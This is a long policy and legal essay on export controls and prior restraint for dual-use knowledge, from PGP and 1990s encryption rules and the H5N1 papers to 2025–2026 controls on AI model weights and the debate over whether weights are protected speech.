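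Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP to let people encrypt email on their personal computers. He released it in June 1991, partly because the Senate was considering a bill that he feared would force companies to build in government access. A friend put it on American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and foreign users had it almost at once. Customs investigators began questioning Zimmermann in 1993, and a grand jury in California heard evidence. He had not sent the program abroad himself, so prosecutors would have had to show that letting someone post it where foreigners could copy it amounted to exporting it, an offence that carried up to ten years in prison.

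In 1995, while the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The State Department had already accepted that a printed book of encryption code could be exported but a disk with the same code could not. The programmer Philip Karn was challenging that distinction in court. Prosecutors dropped the PGP case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

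Zimmermann's company then used the exemption for books to export PGP 5.0. In 1997 it printed the code in twelve volumes, about 6,000 pages, and sent them to Europe. More than 70 volunteers scanned and proofread the pages, producing a full copy of the program outside the United States without anyone exporting it in electronic form. Model weights are too large to export this way. At 5,000 characters a page, Kimi K3 would fill several hundred million pages.

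### The rule changes of 1996 and 2000

The State Department allowed companies to export encryption if it was weak enough. In 1992 the software industry and the NSA agreed on quick approval for certain programs with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key is a number with about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days on about 120 workstations to find the 40-bit key protecting a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The American version of Netscape used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

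On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Industry had wanted the move because the Commerce Department pays more attention to trade, but the president also gave the Justice Department a role in reviewing licences. The new rules still restricted the export of encryption software, even when it was publicly available. They did not restrict printed code, although officials reserved the right to restrict books that a scanner could read.

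The government had serious reasons to keep the export controls. The NSA relied on reading foreign communications, and the FBI feared that encryption would make wiretaps useless. But key recovery attracted few customers, and foreign companies were selling the encryption that American companies couldn't export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Congress was considering bills to loosen the controls, and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit had raised doubts about whether the controls were constitutional.

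Under the rule of 14 January 2000, a company could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. People who posted source code for anyone to use only had to email the government the web address. Embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for source code that uses standard methods, though encryption remained on the control list.

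### What the controls delayed

A National Research Council committee examined these controls in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of its sixteen members received security clearances and heard the classified case for the policy. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It advised the government to loosen them gradually but not abolish them, because the slower spread gave intelligence agencies time to adapt.

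The delay mostly affected products where encryption was one of many features, such as email programs, browsers and operating systems. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could install PGP, but most people, including many criminals and foreign officials, used whatever came with their computer. The companies that sold this software had export lawyers and revenue to lose, unlike volunteers who gave programs away.

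The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so some sold the weaker export version everywhere. Netscape offered both, but Americans had to declare that they were entitled to the strong version before downloading it, and many downloaded the weaker one instead. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau argue in *Privacy on the Line* (1998) that export rules partly served as a domestic restriction that Congress had never passed. Strong encryption also spread slowly because RSA was under an American patent until September 2000, encryption slowed the computers of the time, and few people shopped or banked online before the mid-1990s.

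### FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s, American web servers had to communicate with export browsers as well as American ones, so engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into the standard that protects web traffic. These included 512-bit RSA keys, which were far too short for lasting security. Nobody needed the options after 2000, but they remained in widely used software, and many administrators never switched them off.

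In March 2015 a team that included Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Inria, the French computing institute, revealed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could make some browsers and servers use export-grade RSA keys without the user noticing. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys, as did 9.6 per cent of the million most popular sites. Vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI and the NSA.

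Logjam followed in May, exploiting the export-grade version of another method of agreeing on keys, which Diffie and Hellman had invented. David Adrian and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites and 3.4 per cent of servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

These figures count servers that would accept a weak key, so they don't measure how many people had their messages read. An attacker also had to be able to alter the traffic, and FREAK worked only against browsers with a particular fault. Still, export approval had required the weakness, and ordinary users in every country, including the United States, remained exposed to it long after the intelligence agencies had lost whatever advantage it gave them.

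### The Dutch licence for the H5N1 paper

The EU's dual-use regulation also covers information. It lists dangerous pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu, and requires a licence to export certain technology for producing them from the EU. It exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim.

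In early 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his revised paper to *Science* in Washington. He replied that the work was basic research and at first said he would submit the paper without a licence, although he risked up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. By then the licence requirement could do little to keep the results in Europe, because *Science* had received the original manuscript in 2011 and its reviewers and NSABB members had read it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka did not face the same demand in Wisconsin, because American rules exclude research that scientists intend to publish.

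Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed permission. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the work had a practical aim, to find out how H5N1 could become transmissible through the air, and that the paper went beyond what other scientists had already published. The government argued that it had to read the exemptions narrowly to meet its duty to stop the spread of biological weapons. If an intention to publish were enough for an exemption, any scientist could avoid the law by submitting a paper. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission that the ruling could require licences for a great deal of ordinary research.

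The appeals court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside in July 2015 without deciding who was right. The judges reasoned that Fouchier had received the licence he asked for, so his employer no longer had a legal stake in the case. This left no binding precedent on whether European researchers needed a licence to publish similar papers.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration added model weights to the Commerce Department's export control list as ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights to recipients outside a group of close allies. Officials wanted to stop a rival from obtaining, in a single file, a model that an American company had spent heavily to train.

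The entry excluded published weights. *The open-weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The Commerce Department said that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and that no open model had yet passed the threshold. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a foreign government would gain little by stealing it. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Open models are now about three months behind closed ones, so the entry would cover only the newest closed models.

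The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled American innovation. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement. Companies never had to apply for licences under the rule.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected customers could use it. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring an individual licence before it gave either model to any "foreign person" wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes text that explicitly included deemed exports, so the rule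 also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

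The government's fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that this could produce a working cyberweapon. Officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he said they turned to export law only after the company refused. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed for itself how dangerous it would be if the model spread.

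Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had seen only a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures. The government has not published its technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it overreacted.

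The legal case depended on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, since they are the actual technology. But a customer who sends Fable a question never receives the weights. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it. The government could answer that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, or that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The first argument is a stretch, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules do not treat a program as released just because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code.

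Members of the House asked the Commerce Department in a letter on 18 June whether it had followed the notice procedure for controlling a new technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days.

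The order cut off every user within hours, which nothing the government tried against cryptographers had achieved. It worked only because both models were hosted. If Anthropic had already published the weights, American law would probably have exempted them from export controls as published material. The government could remove that exemption for future models, as it once did for encryption software, if the courts allowed it.

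The day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used a month later to investigate its break-in. Zhipu advertised it as a model that any company could download and run, regardless of borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call these announcements responses to Washington. The order can explain the advertising and perhaps the timing of the release, but work on GLM-5.2 must have begun before it. They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth came before the order, and the models' low prices are a likelier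 cause.

Their objection to the deemed-export rule is stronger. By their figures, foreign-born people make up as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading American laboratories, so the letter shut out many of the engineers who could have fixed the fault that worried the government. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. The answer depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best open one. Even a short delay could have given software makers time to repair serious flaws if Sacks was right about Fable, but if Anthropic was right, anyone could already have found them with another model.

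Kessler told the committee that the episode was also useful because companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they stay out of the voluntary review.

### American proposals against Chinese open models

Export licences control what leaves the United States, so they cannot stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models under a separate power to exclude risky foreign technology from American supply chains. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials that year also considered an official warning about Chinese laboratories, an order making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, and adding the laboratories to the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods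 to the foreign organisations on that list. Listing does not by itself forbid Americans from using what an organisation publishes, but a source told Axios that listing the laboratories would effectively cut off American access to their models.

Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four. The debate resumed when Kimi K3 arrived in July 2026. Chief of staff Susie Wiles joined Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent in considering sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, says that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national security grounds. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them. The administration backed off and turned to making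 American open models more competitive.

Supporters of restrictions worry about stolen technology, hidden vulnerabilities and American companies coming to depend on Chinese suppliers. Sacks replied that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their competition. Both sides have commercial interests. That is a reason to examine their security claims closely, but it does not make the claims false.

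By November officials were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, AsiaOne, 2026). The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure might embarrass well-known companies into switching, but it would not affect a criminal who had downloaded the same weights.

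### China's draft controls

The Chinese government, unlike Washington, can act before the weights of a Chinese model become public. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban 14 of the 40 outright, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The banned exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Exporters of restricted technologies could apply for a licence.

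AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers placing a restricted model on computers overseas. It does not cover letting foreigners use the model over the internet, which Lutnick's letter had restricted. The Chinese approach follows the older idea of an export, in which someone abroad ends up holding the technology, and it would encourage Chinese companies to sell access instead of giving away their weights.

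China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, including models that people can download, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A new model's weights are not public until the developer posts them, so a first release containing restricted technology might still need a licence, even if a simplified one. The American rule of 2025, by contrast, never required permission to publish. The effect of China's draft would depend on what officials require in a simplified application and how often they refuse.

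The commerce ministry says that most AI technology would remain free to export and that it wants to prevent misuse. It calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, sees the revision as a sign that the trade truce with Washington is fragile, and thinks the United States may retaliate. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics says a control is usually not a ban. But exporters would have to register immediately, even for exports already under way, he says in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The ministry took comments until 15 November.

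## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, so an American developer could challenge a ban on publishing its weights in court. The courts have yet to settle whether the amendment protects weights. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, judges accepted that source code can express ideas, but they also upheld restrictions on it, and the ruling most favourable to programmers has no legal force. Those cases decided much less than supporters of open models claim when they say, as they often do, that the cases settled the question by establishing that code is speech.

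### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a legal ban on speech before publication, rather than a penalty afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish classic prior restraints, where a court or official forbids publication outright, from administrative ones, where the speaker must get a licence first, as cryptographers had to under the export rules.

American courts presume that it is unlawful for the government to block publication or to require a licence for it. When the government instead punishes an author after publication, readers can judge the work and a jury can decide whether it broke the law. The public never sees a work that was blocked, so officials can more easily hide a mistake or an abuse. Authors who need a licence may also censor themselves to stay on good terms with the people who grant it.

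The presumption has exceptions. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. But in 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

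### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 a political magazine in Wisconsin sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work, and asked officials to check its accuracy. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret anyway under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers information on the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out. They offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

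In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued an injunction on 26 March against publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends in developing the bomb, which only five countries had, though he did not think anyone could use it to build one in a basement. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He had first proposed mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists, chaired by a lawyer or retired judge, but the two sides did not agree to it.

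The injunction stopped the magazine from publishing for about six months, but it did not stop other people. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a programmer, then sent his own account to another senator and several newspapers. One of them, the Madison *Press Connection*, published it on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on Warren's reasoning (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The Progressive ran the article in its November issue.

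Warren's comparison of mistakes also applies to weights, because a developer cannot recall them once they are released. But Warren could rely on a law Congress had passed against disclosing the particular kind of information in his case, and a judge in an AI case would have no such law. Nobody disputed what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas experts often disagree about how much a new model adds to what people can already do.

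An injunction might hold back a model's weights for longer than one held back Morland's article, because nobody can work out trillions of weights from public sources, as Hansen could with the principles of the bomb. Someone would have to steal the file to get the weights, although other companies could still train similar models.

### Karn's disk

Philip Karn's lawsuit concerned *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several ciphers. In 1994 the State Department let him export the book without a licence but required one for a disk with the same code.

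In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code. In his view, the case depended on why the government wanted to restrict it.

If a rule targets the content of speech, American courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and the government usually fails. If a rule affects speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government then needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and a rule reasonably fitted to that purpose. The Supreme Court used this easier test in 1968 to uphold a man's conviction for burning his draft card.

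Richey applied the easier test because the government wanted to stop foreigners from encrypting their messages, not to suppress Karn's ideas. Karn objected that people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey replied that the disk would save them time and effort, and that judges should not second-guess the president's foreign policy. He did not rule on whether the government could have restricted the book, because it had not tried to. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the export rules had changed, without endorsing his reasoning.

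### Bernstein's program

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he would need a licence to export the program's source code and the academic paper describing it. He sued and won in the lower court. He won again on appeal, by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit case *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999).

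Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion covered encryption software "in its source code form", as cryptographers use it. She compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer. Fletcher answered that programmers also write it for each other to read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, the instructions the computer follows. She did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code.

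Fletcher found that the code was speech, then examined the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. They had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not appeal to a court. She concluded that the system was an unlawful prior restraint.

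On 30 September 1999, less than five months after Judge Fletcher's opinion, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew her opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never ruled. Other judges can use Fletcher's reasoning but do not have to follow it.

### Junger, Corley and later cases

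Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Unlike Bernstein's victory, this ruling is still binding in four states. But the judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. They sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new export rules, and did not decide whether the government could require a licence.

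In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code could be speech but upheld an injunction that stopped Eric Corley from posting or linking to DeCSS, a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted the program, and film studios sued him under a 1998 law against such tools. The court reasoned that the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, regardless of what its code might express to a programmer.

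Later courts have mostly followed this approach. Mark and Scher cite a case in which prosecutors charged an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. He argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charges stand. In 2015 a Texas court declined to suspend a federal rule against posting files for 3D-printed guns.

These rulings do not give people a general right to publish code. Karn and Bernstein challenged much the same licensing system and got opposite results, because Richey focused on the government's purpose and Fletcher on the officials' unlimited discretion. Corley challenged a law in which Congress had banned a specific function, and lost. A developer would therefore have a better chance against a vague licensing system than against a law that clearly defined a dangerous capability.

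### The argument that weights are not speech

Courts have protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that nobody uses weights this way. Someone who knows a little programming can read a few lines of source code and see what they do, but even an expert cannot learn anything useful from a list of a billion weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein concludes that weights, like object code, serve mainly as instructions to a machine, and that a rule against distributing them regulates what they do.

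Rozenshtein argues that even if weights are the best way to teach people about a model, that does not make them speech. He borrows the argument from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who criticised the Junger ruling with the example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to show them how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. Otherwise the First Amendment would cover every object and action that can teach people about itself.

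In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that nobody writes model weights, because the training process produces them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as speech if someone intends it to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand that message. They argue that weights meet neither condition. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also call releasing weights conduct, not speech.

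The claim that nobody writes model weights is less convincing than the claim that nobody can read them. Developers do not set each number by hand, but they choose the training data and decide how the model should answer, often in great detail.

### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes a model's weights from the software that runs them. He treats the software as a set of instructions, which courts let the government regulate fairly freely, and the weights as data that, in a language model, represent an enormous collection of speech.

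He then argues that choosing the training data is an editorial act. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so in his view the weights carry a point of view. He cites China, where officials audit training data to make sure models express approved ideas.

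Paradis argues that it should not matter that people cannot read weights directly, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and the First Amendment protects the music on it. He also argues that speech does not need a clear message to be protected, since the First Amendment covers music without words. He concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of language models.

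The comparison with a compact disc has a weakness, because a disc plays the same song every time, while a model's answer depends on what the user asks, and the model can generate arguments for both sides of a question. Paradis accepts that models transform their data far more than a recording does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes the difference important. His argument covers only language models. He assumes a model of protein folding would get no more protection than other scientific data, so the government might find it easier to restrict some biology models than a chatbot.

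### How much the answer would change

The government could win even if Paradis is right. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by training them to resolve conflicts peacefully. Mark and Scher read the ruling as evidence that the government can restrict speech to prevent a future harm without proving that an attack is imminent.

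The government could also lose if Rozenshtein is right. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. They think courts could also strike down a safety rule if officials set an impossible standard or rejected applications without reading them. But they would have courts uphold a genuine safety test, even if no current model could pass it. They compare such a test to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

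A rule's wording may therefore matter more than the nature of weights. A ban on models that can break into computers on their own seems to regulate function. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon examines text, so Mark and Scher think a court might apply strict scrutiny to it.

Users may have rights of their own. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is not speech, since people have a right to play it. In 2024 he thought this argument would seldom help open models, because most people used hosted models and did not need the weights. His reasoning is less persuasive after the Hugging Face break-in, when investigators had to turn to an open-weight model. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency that the First Amendment might require it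 to tailor any rules on open models.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment covers what models write. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that models' answers are speech. Salib (2024) disagrees, because a chatbot can express innumerable opinions that neither its maker nor its user holds, though he would still give some protection to AI as a tool for human speech. If Barthold is right, a ban on weights could still be lawful, but developers could argue that it restricts what people can read.

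The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, applied the slogan "code is still speech" to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. It objected more specifically that officials had acted without clear and fair standards, the main fault Fletcher found in the encryption rules. EFF argued separately that the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a court has suspended for now, punished the company for publicly refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. A company can make that argument whether or not weights are speech, because its public statements are certainly speech.

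### Safeguards for a licensing system

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the status of weights is unclear, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before that is settled.

The Supreme Court set out several of those protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required a short, fixed time limit and a prompt decision by a judge, and it required the censor, not the cinema, to go to court and prove that the film was unlawful. Mark and Scher add that there must be clear standards for approving or refusing a licence. Courts demand less of a system that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, but a judge might not see a ban on weights that way.

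None of the American arrangements so far would meet all four conditions. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 gave Anthropic no published standard and no deadline for a decision. The August review framework is voluntary, so it may not be a prior restraint, but its criteria are secret. If Congress made it compulsory and the criteria stayed secret, developers could challenge it on the same grounds as Bernstein did.

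Clear standards and court review would be difficult to combine with secret hacking tests. Officials could still publish the level of danger that would justify a refusal, and a judge could examine the tests in private. But the secrecy can extend to the ruling itself. In *The Progressive* case, when the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he replied in a classified opinion that its editors were not allowed to read.

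The burden of proof is a bigger problem for people who want strict regulation. Mark and Scher favour a system in which developers must show that a model is safe before release, as drug companies must for new drugs. But one of the safeguards they list requires the government to justify a refusal. A law could reconcile the two by requiring developers to supply test results and officials to prove to a court that the results show a serious danger. Developers could then release models in doubtful cases, although nobody could undo a release that turned out to be a mistake.

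Governments could require developers to publish information instead of requiring licenses, but such laws also raise First Amendment questions. The AI company xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, but Lawfare reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company's appeal is pending.

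### European law

These rulings apply only in the United States. In Europe, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to give and receive information, but lets governments restrict it for reasons that include national security and public safety. A restriction must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society", which judges take to mean proportionate to the danger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects expression and scientific research, subject to a similar test.

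The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints closely but does not presume that they are unlawful. In 1991 it ruled on British injunctions against newspapers that wanted to report the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. It accepted the injunctions up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, but found that keeping them afterwards violated Article 10 because the secrets were already public.

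The European Court of Human Rights has also read Article 10 broadly enough to cover the means of sharing information. In 2013 it accepted that Article 10 applied to two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, but found that their convictions for helping users infringe copyright were justified. A European court might therefore spend less time on whether weights are speech and more on how dangerous the model is, whether people can already get something similar, and whether a milder rule would work.

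## Redaction with access for a few: the H5N1 papers

A milder rule than a ban lets a journal print a paper's conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The NSABB recommended this for the two H5N1 papers in 2011. The authors and editors would remove the details, and the government would share them only with the scientists and health officials who needed them. The government never worked out how to restrict access in this way, and the plan collapsed within about four months. AI companies have had much less trouble limiting access to chosen users, as long as the model stays on their own servers.

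### The advice to redact

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had paid for both studies. Fouchier sent his paper from Rotterdam to *Science* in Washington, and Kawaoka sent his from Wisconsin to *Nature* in London. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013), a report for Congress, says the NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their papers. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), a critique by a retired judge who had served on the NSABB, says White House security staff then saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the board for advice.

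By the time the board began its review in October, Fouchier had already described his results at the conference in Malta. He reportedly declined to name the genetic changes that let the virus spread, according to BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Making avian influenza aerosol-transmissible in mammals* (2012), a background paper for the countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. His audience therefore learned that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, but not which changes allowed it to. The board never tried to keep the virus's ability to adapt secret. It thought health officials needed to know, since nobody had been sure of it before.

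The board reached its advice on 21 November, and the government announced it on 20 December. Paul Keim, then the board's acting chairman, recalls in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012) that members voted unanimously against publishing the papers in full but were divided over recommending redacted versions instead. The board had never before asked a journal to leave anything out. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) notes that in 2005 the board reviewed two papers on reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, which killed at least 50 million people, and supported publishing both.

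The redacted papers would have reported the main result but left out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to add material, including the purpose of the research, its possible benefits and the safety precautions in their laboratories. The changes were voluntary. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that neither the board nor the department that had asked for its advice had legal authority over the articles. The journals agreed to consider redaction, but only if qualified researchers could still get the full details.

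NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the board's advice public. The government promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need. It had not decided who would qualify or who would run the system.

### The Geneva meeting

On 30 December the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that the affair could undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members had adopted that year (statement collected in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012). Under the framework, which had taken years to negotiate, countries send samples of dangerous flu viruses to an international network of laboratories and in return share in the benefits of the research, such as vaccines. Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, had stopped sending most of its samples in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used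 them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford.

A secret American annex to the H5N1 papers looked like a return to the old arrangement. Countries with outbreaks would have supplied the viruses, and officials in Washington would have decided which of those countries' scientists could read the results. Governments that objected could have stopped sending samples, which would have harmed flu monitoring everywhere.

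The WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The 22 participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim and representatives of the institute that had funded the studies, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). The WHO had invited only people with some role in the research, in supplying the viruses or in carrying out a solution, so flu specialists were likely to outnumber security experts.

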